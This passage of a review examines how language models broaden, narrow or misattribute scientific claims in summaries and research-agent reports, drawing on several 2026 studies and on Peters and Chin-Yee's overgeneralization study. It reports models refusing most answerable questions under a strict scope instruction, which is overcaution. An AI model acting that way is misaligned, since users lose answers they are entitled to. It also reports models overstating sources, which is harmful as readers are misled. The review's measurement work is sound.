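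It goes too far in also treating "according to the document" as a hedge, because that phrase identifies the source and leaves the claim at full strength. The instructions to the judge are also inconsistent, because their example of an acceptable disclaimer begins with "The study claims".

People normally say that someone "confirmed" something only if they think it is true. A model that writes "a study confirmed that vaccines alter human DNA" is therefore endorsing a claim it believes is false, which is dishonest by even the simplest definition. "The researchers say they confirmed that vaccines alter human DNA" preserves the researchers' certainty without endorsing the claim. "Reported" and "concluded" are also neutral, and a model should use them whether or not it agrees with the result. If it writes "found" for results it agrees with and "claimed" for the rest, it is judging the results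 without explaining why.

This flaw in the rule probably affects the gaps less than the individual rates. A model that began every summary with "according to the document" would lose marks on both halves of each pair, so the gap would change little.

Telling a model not to comment can prevent the best responses. In another test, Zahraei and colleagues told the models to report only what the document stated and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgment. GPT-4o's faithfulness to claims it rejected rose from 78.6% to 96.1%, but Gemma 3 12B's fell from 86.7% to 80.1%. Gemma's faithfulness fell by 26 points on claims about social groups, where it had often reported the claim and added a separate disclaimer, which the instruction forbade.

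### When a true source answers a different question

A source can also be accurate but about the wrong year, place or person. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 959 multiple-choice questions. One type of question asks for a state's minimum wage on a certain date and comes with a passage giving the correct figure for another date. A model that answers with that figure applies a true claim to a date it doesn't cover.

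The six models tested were open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On questions they could answer correctly without a passage, an out-of-scope passage led them to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time. A false passage about the right date, place or person did so 75.4% of the time. When the models also saw a passage with the correct answer, these rates fell to 0.9% and 21.0%. Out-of-scope facts are therefore mainly a danger when the model has no passage with the correct answer, such as when a search finds only one paper on roughly the right topic.

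Wang and colleagues then asked the models whether the passage applied to the question. The models recognized the mismatch in only 62.4% of cases, although the passage stated its scope explicitly. Even when a model correctly judged that the passage didn't apply, it chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time, though the judgment and the answer came from separate requests.

Telling the models to use only applicable passages, and otherwise to say that they had too little information, reduced wrong answers from 29.3% to 15.1%. But correct answers also fell, from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models declined to answer 77.9% of the questions. They were mostly following the instruction, since they weren't supposed to use outside knowledge, but someone who wanted the answer would have been worse off.

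These results are weak evidence about leading models because the models tested were small and answered without reasoning first. One of them, OLMo 2 13B, also raised the average from 20.6% to 29.3% because it was misled by 72.8% of the out-of-scope passages. Newer models seem to be better at checking scope than at respecting it while they write. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), models overstated how much of a research question a published paper answered, but when they checked the papers separately, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. A second pass to check scope could therefore catch many errors in a model's first draft.

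### Reporting the claim and the doubt separately

Zahraei and colleagues argue that training should treat representing what a source says and responding with what the model believes as separate duties. A model trained this way would report a source's claim at its original strength, attribute it to the source, and give its own doubts in a separate sentence. For the memory study, it could write: "The authors conclude that X improves memory. They tested 40 students on one word list, so the study can't show whether X helps older people or other kinds of memory."

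This is the best default for a summary. Someone with the paper can check the first sentence against the abstract and the second against the methods. It also limits the damage when the model's doubt is mistaken. That is bound to happen, because important new findings often contradict what a model learned in training. Readers never learn of a finding that the model silently corrects, but they can still look at the evidence if the model reports it with an unnecessary warning. Misplaced suspicion is a real risk. When Zahraei and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason before summarizing, it was faithful to only 42.4% of the documents whose claims it accepted, often because it treated the others as parodies or thought experiments.

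The most serious objection is that readers may remember the claim and forget the warning. None of these studies tested readers' memory, but the past tense made no difference to readers of Clelland and Haigh's headlines, which is a bad sign. A warning in its own sentence is harder to miss than a verb ending, but easier to cut when someone quotes the summary. If a false claim could cause serious harm, the model should put the correction first, as in "Vaccines do not alter DNA, although this document says they do."

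Warnings also lose their value if they appear everywhere. If half of all abstracts go beyond their evidence, as in the audit of AI papers, and a model commented on each one, readers would soon skip the comments. A short, specific fact such as "They tested 40 students" is more useful than a general caution such as "further research is needed". The model should add a longer comment only if the gap between the claim and the evidence could change what the reader believes or does.

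When there is room for only one short sentence, the model should state what the evidence supports and write "students who took X recalled about three more words from a list". This omits the paper's broad conclusion but is faithful to its reported results. Repeating "X improves memory" without attribution would be worse, because the reader would take it as the model's own view. If the model has seen only the abstract and the abstract doesn't describe the sample, it can't write the narrower sentence. It should then attribute the conclusion to the paper and mention that it has read only the abstract.

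The right answer also depends on what the user asked for. Someone who asks for a summary of a paper wants to know what it claims. But if the user asks "Does X improve memory?", replying "the paper concludes that it does" would avoid the question. The model should give its own answer, and make it only as strong as the evidence supports: "One small study found that X helped students remember a list of words the next day. That isn't enough to tell whether it would help you."

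## How often models broaden claims when summarizing one study

Peters and Chin-Yee provide the most direct evidence on how often models broaden the claims of a single study. They applied the wording standard, counting a summary as an error if it claimed more than the study's authors had, even if the evidence supported the broader claim. Three of the ten models they tested overgeneralized in more than half of their summaries of medical abstracts under at least one prompt. But that result depends heavily on verb tense, and developers have since replaced all ten models.

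### How the study worked

The researchers collected 200 abstracts, 25 from each of eight journals, working backwards from December 2023. Half came from four medical journals (*The Lancet*, *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*). The rest came from *Nature*, *Science* and two other journals that cover many fields. They also collected 100 full articles about clinical studies from the medical journals.

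Four models that were popular in January 2024 summarized all 200 abstracts. Six newer models, added in March 2025, summarized only the medical abstracts. Versions of GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek also summarized the full articles. Together, the models produced 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of articles.

Some models received three prompts. The simple prompt was only a request for a summary. The step-by-step prompt added "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had improved accuracy in an earlier study of other tasks. The accuracy prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

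Two researchers then checked whether each text stated its results using a generic, a present-tense claim, or a recommendation. They classified a text's conclusion as "generalized" if it had at least one of these features and "restricted" otherwise. If the abstract was restricted and the summary was generalized, they recorded an overgeneralization. The reverse was an undergeneralization.

A third researcher coded 100 of the texts by the same rules, without knowing which came from models. Peters and Chin-Yee report agreement of 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. This high agreement shows that different people can apply the rules consistently, but it doesn't show whether the rules pick out the changes that mislead readers.

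### Results by model and prompt

The table covers the six newer models. Each cell shows how many of 100 summaries were broader than the abstract, followed by how many were narrower.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 / 2 | 57 / 1 | 73 / 0 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 / 3 | 58 / 3 | 61 / 1 |
| DeepSeek | 29 / 3 | 51 / 3 | 67 / 0 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 / 5 | not tested | not tested |
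| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 / 2 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 / 3 | 26 / 7 | 8 / 4 |

Peters and Chin-Yee say they focused on overgeneralization because it was far more frequent than the reverse. But 80 of the 100 medical abstracts had restricted conclusions, which gave the models four times as many chances to broaden a claim as to narrow one, so it is fairer to compare rates. With the simple prompt, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of the 80 restricted abstracts (89%) and narrowed 2 of the 20 generalized ones (10%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14 of the 80 (18%) and narrowed 3 of the 20 (15%). LLaMA 3.3 was clearly biased towards broader claims. Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have erred about equally in both directions, although 20 abstracts are too few to be sure.

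Asking for accuracy made most of the models overgeneralize more. Across all of them, the accuracy prompt roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's overgeneralizations rose from 29 to 67, while LLaMA 3.3's hardly changed because it had only nine restricted abstracts left to broaden. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 14 to 8. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who think of a pink elephant more often after being told not to, but they did not test this explanation. Their result is a good reason not to rely on that instruction, but they tried only one wording, and other requests for accuracy might work better.

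The step-by-step prompt had no significant effect overall because it increased overgeneralization in some models and reduced it in others. DeepSeek's overgeneralizations rose from 29 to 51, and LLaMA 3.3's fell from 71 to 57.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, made a larger difference. In 400 summaries collected at a temperature of 0, the least random setting, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. But many chat websites don't let users change the temperature, and summaries collected through those websites did not differ significantly from the ones at 0.7.

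Peters and Chin-Yee also report that newer models tended to do worse than older ones. With the simple prompt, the share of medical summaries with generalized conclusions rose from 51% for LLaMA 2 to 89% for LLaMA 3.3. It rose from 50% for GPT-4 Turbo to 65% for ChatGPT-4o, then fell to 41% for ChatGPT-4.5. Claude's share also grew, from 19% for Claude 2 to 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 40% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

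The researchers nevertheless recommend Claude, because none of its versions differed significantly from the abstracts. Their results support this recommendation well for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 40% is practically the same as ChatGPT-4.5's 41%. Both are about twice the abstracts' 20%, yet the researchers list ChatGPT-4.5 among the six models that did differ significantly. Its p-value, which measures how easily chance could produce such a difference, was 0.047, too high to meet the stricter threshold of 0.025 that they had set for this comparison.

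### Why an odds ratio is not "times more likely"

The largest number in the paper is an odds ratio of about 39 for LLaMA 3.3, which the paper describes as a 39 times higher tendency to generalize. The model's summaries can't have been 39 times as likely as the abstracts to have generalized conclusions, because 20% of the abstracts had them, and 39 times 20% is 780%.

The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were generalized and 80 were not, so the odds were 20/80, or 0.25. Of LLaMA 3.3's summaries with the simple prompt, 89 were generalized and 11 were not, so the odds were 89/11, or about 8.1. This gives two very different comparisons:

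ratio of shares = 0.89 / 0.20 = 4.45

odds ratio = (0.89 / 0.11) / (0.20 / 0.80) ≈ 32

The published figure is 39 rather than 32 because it comes from a regression that covers all the prompts and accounts for several summaries sharing the same abstract. The odds ratio and the ratio of shares are nearly equal when an event is rare, but they diverge as it becomes more common, because the odds grow without limit as the share approaches 100%. The next table compares the two ratios for four of the models, using shares from the simple prompt and the published odds ratios.

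| Model | Abstracts generalized | Summaries generalized | Ratio of shares | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 20% | 89% | 4.45 | 39 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 20% | 65% | 3.25 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 70.5% | 1.31 | 2.6 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 54% | 67% | 1.24 | 2.6 |

The paper describes the last two models as "about 2.6 times more likely" to produce generalized conclusions, but their shares were only about 1.3 times those of the abstracts. The temperature result, "76% less likely", overstates the difference in the same way. If 70% of a model's summaries had generalized conclusions, cutting the odds by 76% would reduce that share to about 36%, roughly half.

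The most quoted result compares the models with human experts. *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service that summarizes new research for doctors, had covered all 100 full articles. Its summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they had generalized conclusions. The model-written summaries did, and their odds of having generalized conclusions were 4.85 times those of the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper's abstract gives this odds ratio but describes it as "nearly five times more likely".

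The models were clearly worse than the experts, but "five times" exaggerates the difference. The actual difference depends on what share of the experts' summaries had generalized conclusions, which the paper shows only in a chart. If that share was 10%, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models' share at 35%, or 3.5 times as high. If it was 30%, the models' share would be about 68%, or 2.3 times as high. If the experts' share was above 21%, the models' share could not be 4.85 times as high, because it would exceed 100%.

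News coverage repeated the phrase, often with less context. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a press release from Peters's own university, Utrecht, uses "nearly five times as likely" without mentioning odds. Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings* and Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* both apply the figure to all 4,900 summaries, but only the 600 summaries of full articles had expert-written counterparts.

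Dolan (2025) made a different mistake in *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies*, writing that summaries from newer models were "up to 73% more likely" to overgeneralize. The 73% figure is how often LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized with the accuracy prompt. The share of texts with generalized conclusions rose from 20% in the abstracts to 93% in those summaries, an increase of 365%, so Dolan's wording understates the result.

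*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) also repeats the phrase, reporting that model-written summaries are "nearly five times more likely" than human-written ones to overgeneralize. The paper omits the odds ratio and doesn't mention that the comparison covered only medical articles, a few GPT and DeepSeek models, and one group of expert writers.

### How much of the result is about tense

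Peters and Chin-Yee published a breakdown by type of change for the four older models. The table shows how many summaries of the 200 abstracts contained each change with the simple prompt.

| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | LLaMA 2 70B | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any overgeneralization | 23 | 41 | 43 | 10 |
| Past to present tense | 23 | 41 | 43 | 10 |
| Non-generic to generic | 31 | 51 | 53 | 13 |
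| Description to advice | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Advice to description | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 |

The first two rows are identical, as they are for the other two prompts, because of how the coding rules define a generic. It must be a present-tense statement, and recommendations such as "should be considered" are normally in the present tense too, so a summary can almost never become generalized without gaining a present-tense claim. The number of new generics is higher than the total because some abstracts already had a present-tense claim, and the researchers had therefore classed them as generalized from the start.

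The overall rate effectively measures how often a model wrote a present-tense result when the abstract had none. The researchers did not publish this breakdown for the newer models but used the same definitions for them.

Advice contributed very little. With the simple prompt, all four models removed recommendations more often than they added them.

The effect of tense also explains why the results depend so much on the type of journal. Top medical journals often prefer the past tense for results, and only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had generalized conclusions. The other 88 of the 108 generalized abstracts came from journals that cover many fields. For those journals, the four older models produced between 83 and 91 generalized summaries with the simple prompt, almost the same number as the abstracts. So for these models, nearly all of the net broadening happened in medicine, where the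 models didn't follow the style of the abstracts.

Some of the summaries counted as errors hardly differ from their sources. One abstract reported that among adults with obesity, weight-loss surgery "was associated with" a lower incidence of certain cancers than no surgery. DeepSeek wrote that "the study concluded that bariatric surgery is associated with" a lower incidence, and kept both the comparison and the restriction to adults with obesity. It would be harsh to call the change from "was" to "is" a distortion, because either tense is normal English after "concluded that" and the sentence attributes the claim to the study.

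Other examples are much more serious. One abstract reported that a procedure for severely blocked leg arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no conventional surgical options. DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option" that offered "significant benefits" in saving limbs. Showing that a procedure can be carried out is a much weaker result than showing that it works. But this summary received the same score in the coding as the one about weight-loss surgery.

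The scheme also misses changes that don't involve tense. "Dulaglutide was an effective and safe treatment option for youths with type 2 diabetes" would count as restricted, although it leaves out the same trial details as LLaMA 3.3's present-tense version. One of the researchers' recommendations is that developers automatically instruct models to summarize studies in the past tense. That would reduce the measured error rate almost by definition, without restoring any missing detail. And in Clelland and Haigh's experiment on headlines, the past tense did not change how many patients readers expected to benefit.

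The rates are best read as a measure of how well models preserve one visible signal of scope. They include some harmless changes and omit some harmful ones, so the true rate of misleading summaries could be higher or lower.

### Whether a broader summary is always an error

Some generalizations are warranted. If many trials have shown that a drug works, it is reasonable to believe that "the drug reduces heart attacks", even if the abstract of the latest trial uses only the past tense, "reduced". The coding would still count a summary that switched to the present tense as an overgeneralization.

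Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generalizing is essential to science and that generics can make findings easier to understand. They did not assess whether any of the broader claims were warranted. They argue that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get the claims made in it, and that its authors may have avoided broader claims because their evidence was too weak. They apply this even to summaries that add "may" or "suggests" to a broader claim. This is a good argument that such summaries misattribute claims to the text, but it does not show that readers end up with a false belief about the drug.

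In the newsletter post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects to the study's choice of baseline. He argues that abstracts are unusually cautious, particularly in elite medical journals, and that authors claim much more in their discussion sections. Readers expect a summary to explain what a finding means, so some broadening is part of summarizing. In his view, the study measures fidelity to a text and can't distinguish exaggeration from ordinary scientific inference.

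Grawitch is right that the study can't make that separation. But his description of abstracts is doubtful, since Thelwall found that papers in most of the journals tested stated their main result less strongly in the discussion than in the abstract. Grawitch is thinking partly of speculation about theory and mechanisms, so he and Thelwall could both be partly right.

The experts who write for *Journal Watch* condensed the same articles without making significantly more generalized claims than the articles did, which shows that a good summary can keep the original scope. Grawitch replies that this is a narrow genre written for clinicians. Peters and Chin-Yee agree that other writers, such as university press officers, might generalize more, and they didn't tell the models to write for clinicians. The comparison therefore doesn't show that most human writers would keep the original scope.

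Longer summaries are also more likely to be counted as generalized, because one present-tense claim is enough to put the whole text in that category. Suppose each sentence about results has a 10% chance of containing such a claim. A summary with three of these sentences would be counted as generalized 27% of the time, and one with eight would be counted 57% of the time, even though both were written with equal care. *Not too long do read* (2025), which tested one-sentence-style summaries of scientific papers, found extreme variation in the length of models' output. Peters and Chin-Yee adjusted for temperature, prompt and retesting but not for length, so some of the differences between models could come from how much each one wrote.

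Length is unlikely to fully explain these results. Full articles are far longer than their summaries, yet the model-written summaries had generalized conclusions much more often than the articles did (odds ratio 6.72). Counting the share of claims that changed, instead of the share of texts with at least one change, would remove the effect of length.

### Newer models and other fields

No published study appears to have repeated this test on models from late 2025 or 2026. Peters and colleagues surveyed ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 about how they interpret findings but didn't ask them to summarize any, and research on reports built from many sources examines a different task. The rates above therefore don't show how often current models broaden claims.

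The closest thing to a retest is an informal test by Grawitch, who used the three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarize Peters and Chin-Yee's own article. The same kinds of generalization did not reliably appear. He calls this result anecdotal, and it involved only one article.

In *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, Lindskog, Öttl and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 on a two-part set of expert recommendations about recovery from knee injuries. Three physiotherapists rated 300-word summaries without knowing who or what had written them. They also rated answers, based on those summaries, to misleading questions such as whether weight-bearing should be unrestricted from the first day "for all meniscus repairs". Ratings of the models' work did not differ significantly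 from ratings of human experts' work.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. With only two source texts and one output per prompt, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The physiotherapists rated general qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and did not check each claim for changes in scope. The source material also consisted of recommendations, so the study couldn't test whether models turn findings into advice.

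Evidence from a different task suggests that some recent models may now make claims too weak or too narrow. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer-science papers written before ChatGPT existed, so that the paragraphs would hold up under peer review. GPT-4o weakened 15% of the original claims or limited them to the tested settings. GPT-6-astra did this to 38% of the claims and retracted another 7.9%, explicitly denying the original version. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or limited 12% and retracted 0.4%.

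The wording of the request strongly affected the results. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, GPT-6-astra added no more unsupported qualifications than the authors had used themselves. Asking for a scientifically accurate paragraph led it to add about 80% as many unsupported qualifications as mentioning peer review did, and to retract claims just as often. In Peters and Chin-Yee's test, by contrast, asking for accuracy made most models' claims broader.

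Since one test involved summarizing and the other revising, the contrast doesn't show that models have shifted from broadening claims to narrowing them. Still, researchers who run a new test of summaries should check as carefully for claims that become too narrow as for claims that become too broad. Some of the narrowing was justified. Two PhD students compared GPT-6-astra's revisions with the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected claims the authors had overstated, while most of the added qualifications were redundant.

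There is even less evidence about other fields. Only the four older models summarized abstracts from outside the medical journals, and most of those abstracts were already generalized. Thelwall found that authors' claims were weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in formal sciences such as mathematics. A model that writes every summary at the same strength would overstate findings in some fields and understate them in others, so how often it broadens claims from medical trials is a poor guide to how often it does so in history or engineering.

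## Overstated conclusions in research reports and cited answers

A research agent is a language model system that searches the web, collects documents and writes a long report with citations. Even if every sentence in the report agrees with the source it cites, the conclusion can be stronger than the sources together support. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Tiasa Singha Roy, Manya Wadhwa and Greg Durrett call this "smoothing". It materially affected about a quarter of the main conclusions from the best of the seven systems they tested, and about nine-tenths from the worst. Zhang and colleagues tested short clinical answers and found that fewer than 4% of cited claims covered a broader population than their source did. Both results can be right, because the first study counted main conclusions and the second counted individual cited claims.

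### How combining sources adds new ways to overstate

One new kind of error comes from combining findings that nobody has tested together. An agent wrote that combining three techniques for saving computation "ensures" that very large AI models can run without long delays. The papers it cited showed that each technique helps in some settings, but none tested all three together. Tests of each technique alone don't show how much computation the three would save in combination. If each cuts computation by 30% and the savings are independent, together they leave 0.7³ of the original, or about 34%, a saving of 66%. If all three remove the same wasted work, the saving is still only 30%.

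Dropping a condition is a familiar error in summaries of single studies, but when an answer draws on many sources, the condition may be in a different document from the finding. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, asked the search service Perplexity "Should we all get vaccinated?" It strongly recommended vaccination for everyone, although some documents it had retrieved described exceptions, such as people with severe allergies. A check that looks for one supporting document per claim would pass this answer. In another of their examples, all six claims had a supporting document, but other documents contradicted four of them.

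Agents also present questions as settled when their sources leave them open. One report said that a method for training a shared model without pooling institutions' data "fundamentally resolves" the problems caused by differences between their datasets. The cited papers showed only that the method reduces those problems.

Older models were also overconfident, even when researchers chose their sources. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind 100 reviews by Cochrane, a non-profit organization that assesses medical evidence. The models had to say whether a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, and could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest, matched the reviewers on 62% of 284 questions. None of the models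 was as sceptical of weak studies as the reviewers were. The models had only the abstract for about two-thirds of the articles, which may explain some of the disagreement.

The wording of a question can encourage these errors. If a user asks which of two approaches is more promising, the agent has to pick one and may leave out the evidence that makes the choice difficult. Singha Roy and colleagues repeatedly saw this omission, as well as broad overviews that applied a single finding to a whole topic. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link each key claim to specific evidence and "surface contradictions rather than smoothing them away".

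### How SmoothScore grades a conclusion

Singha Roy and colleagues built an automatic grader called SmoothScore. It compares each main conclusion with the full text of every document the report cites, in four steps:

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, typically four to eight, in the report's own words. It keeps any hedges and conditions.
2. Two agents go through each cited document. The support agent collects evidence for the conclusion, and the skeptic agent collects evidence that contradicts or limits it.
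3. A model sorts the evidence by aspect, so that findings about cost, for example, are next to other findings about cost.
4. An LLM judge reads the conclusion and the sorted evidence and gives a score from 1 to 5.

GPT-5 was the judge, and the smaller GPT-5 mini did the rest of the work. One conclusion was that reinforcement learning that rewards a model for answers a program can check would become a mainstream part of training models to reason. The support agent found 61 pieces of evidence, including a model whose score on a math contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during such training. The skeptic agent found 77, including a strong reasoning model that learned from only 1,000 examples without this method. The judge gave the conclusion a 2.

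That is a mild score for a conclusion with more evidence against it than for it, but the judge is instructed to look for the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence, not to count items. Here, it was enough to add that the method depends on having answers a program can check. The judge must also consider how much the conclusion asserts, because a single sound counterexample refutes "X always works", while a few failures of X don't refute "X can work".

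The table applies the scale to an invented conclusion, "the drug prevents migraines in adults".

| Score | Smallest repair | What the cited trials might show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | It prevented migraines in a wide range of adults |
| 2 | Add a caveat | It worked slightly less well in people over 65 |
| 3 | Change the scope or certainty | It worked in women, and no trial enrolled men |
| 4 | Narrow or rebalance the conclusion | About half the trials found no benefit |
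| 5 | Replace the conclusion | The trials measured how long migraines lasted, not how often they occurred |

Singha Roy and colleagues call a conclusion materially smoothed if it scores 3 or more, because a reader would then come away with a different understanding than the repaired version would give. The scale measures only overstatement, so a needlessly weak conclusion can still score 1.

### Results for seven systems

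The 125 questions came from four sets of research tasks. The researchers used two sets whole and picked 35 questions from the other two, choosing ones that had no single right answer and required combining findings from a body of literature. The table shows the lowest and highest rates across the four sets.

| System | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 25–27% | 1–3% |
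| GPT Luna 5.6 | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

QUEST and DR Tulu are open research agents. The GPT and Claude models used their developers' ordinary web search tools. For every system, most flagged conclusions scored exactly 3, so the typical fault was a missing condition or too much certainty. Conclusions that the evidence contradicted were much less common.

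Gemini's reports were the longest and cited the most documents, 31 to 49 on average, but volume alone doesn't explain its result. Systems that cited more documents did tend to score worse, and a skeptic agent with more documents to search will probably find more objections. Among reports by the same system, however, the number of documents made almost no difference (a correlation of 0.03). Many of Gemini's flagged conclusions used absolute wording. One was that combining satellite positioning with other sensors "ensures" that a fake signal can't mislead a self-driving car, although the sources described cases in which this defence fails.

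### How far to trust the rates

Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions by hand, without knowing which system had written each one. They gave the same score to 58% and were within one point of each other on 96%. The judge agreed with the first annotator about as often, with 56% and 93%. But a one-point difference can move a conclusion from 2 to 3, the lowest score counted in the headline rate.

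Of the conclusions that the judge scored 3 or more, the first annotator gave 62% a score of 3 or more too. If that share held for every system, the annotator would confirm overstatement in about 15–17% of Sol's conclusions and 53–58% of Gemini's. But these figures leave out conclusions that the judge passed and the annotator would have flagged. The full calculation is

overstated share = flagged share × 0.62 + unflagged share × miss rate

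The researchers don't report the judge's miss rate. On the largest question set, the judge flagged 29% of Luna's conclusions, and 62% of that is 18%. If the annotator would also have flagged 10% of the remaining 71%, the total would be 25%, close to the judge's 29%.

Applying 62% to every system is probably wrong anyway. The sample covered three systems, and the judge exaggerated the differences between them.

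| System | Annotator's mean score | GPT-5's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 1.96 | 1.71 |
| DR Tulu | 2.16 | 2.60 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 2.71 | 3.04 |

The judge was more lenient than the annotator with Luna and harsher with DR Tulu and Gemini, so Luna's published rate may be too low and the other two are probably too high. The order of the systems is more reliable than the percentages. Two other models the researchers tried as judges gave all three systems higher scores but ranked them the same way. The sample did not include Sol, QUEST or either Claude model, so the evidence for their places in the ranking is weaker.

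### Whether reading the sources helps

Agents rarely opened the pages they cited. On the largest question set, Luna opened 19% of them, and 45 of its 65 reports didn't draw on any opened page. It relied mostly on search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters (roughly 90 words), which is too short to include most of a paper's limitations. Sol opened 28%, Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% and Claude Opus 5.5 opened 1%. The Claude figures count only pages fetched in full, but Anthropic's search tool also returns encrypted page content, so the Claude models may have read more than the researchers could see.

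Opening the cited pages doesn't guarantee a careful conclusion. QUEST opened 74% of the pages it cited, but the judge still flagged 55% of its conclusions on the same questions. A second model reads each page and gives QUEST only the extracts relevant to what it was looking for, which could leave out the page's qualifications.

To test whether reading more would help, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 write reports again on 61 questions. In some runs, they turned off web search and gave each model the full text of the documents its first report had cited. In others, they told the model to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements between sources, avoid combining findings into a stronger claim, and use conclusive language only when the evidence clearly warranted it. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

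| What the model had | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Combining the instructions with the documents removed more than half of the overstated conclusions in both models, more than the sum of their separate effects. For Luna, the instructions alone reduced overstated conclusions by about 4 points and the documents alone by about 6, but together they reduced them by 17. An instruction to state a study's conditions is little help to a model that has seen only a 90-word excerpt.

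This is good evidence that developers can reduce overstatement, but the size of the improvement should be treated with some caution, because the instructions closely match what the judge penalizes and SmoothScore can't detect conclusions that have become too weak. For example, one model's first report on how AI systems can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones recommended protecting old knowledge with soft limits instead of freezing it permanently. The judge gave this a 4, because the sources also supported freezing. The revised version listed freezing and soft limits as options and scored 1. It is more faithful to the sources, but it no longer includes a recommendation for readers who want to know which to choose. The researchers looked at examples and thought the main conclusions usually remained, but they didn't measure this.

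Liu and colleagues got a much less encouraging result from a similar experiment. They gave three smaller models conflicting passages on 100 contested topics, asked for short reports, and measured the share of claims that at least one passage supported and another contradicted. Detailed instructions to hedge and report conflicts lowered this share only from 51% to 50% for GPT-5.4 mini, and raised it from 54% to 56% for Qwen3-32B.

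Their scoring may be partly responsible, as they point out. They split each report into its smallest claims, so "One study found a benefit and another found none" becomes two claims. Each conflicts with a source, so a balanced sentence counts against the report twice. SmoothScore keeps the two halves together and would probably accept the sentence.

Supplying full documents also uses many tokens, about 117,000 per report for Luna and 324,000 for Sonnet 5. Giving the model the evidence that the support and skeptic agents collected and asking it to revise its draft uses fewer. Singha Roy and colleagues found that this raised the reports' scores on an expert-written checklist by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5, at least as much as supplying the full documents did. The checklist measures a report's overall quality, so the effect on overstatement is still unknown.

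### Much lower rates in clinical answers

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models on 222 questions that a model had written from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Each model received the relevant guideline sections and answered in two or three short sentences, supporting every claim with a word-for-word quotation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then judged whether the quotations supported every point in each claim.

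If they didn't, the judge classified the problem. In "scope inflation", the claim covers a wider population than the quotation does. In "strength inflation", a recommendation is firmer or more certain in the claim than in the quotation. An "unsupported addition" is a point that isn't in the quotation. The table shows results for five of the models, as shares of claims that had at least one accurate quotation.

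| Model | Fully supported | Unsupported addition | Strength inflation | Scope inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 19% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 19% | 5% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38% | 54% | 6% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38% | 58% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 60% | 4% | 2% |

Across all 14 models, scope inflation ranged from 0.7% to 3.6%, strength inflation from 1.7% to 7.7% and unsupported additions from 16% to 60%. In one such addition, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but its quotation didn't say when to start. This detail narrows the claim rather than overgeneralizing it. The additions were rarely invented. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search the guideline sections, it found a supporting passage for 87–98% of the additions it checked, depending on which model had written them.

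Most additions therefore came from quoting too little. When the researchers changed the instructions to require quotations that support every point, the share of fully supported claims rose by 11 percentage points on average, and the quotations became about a quarter longer.

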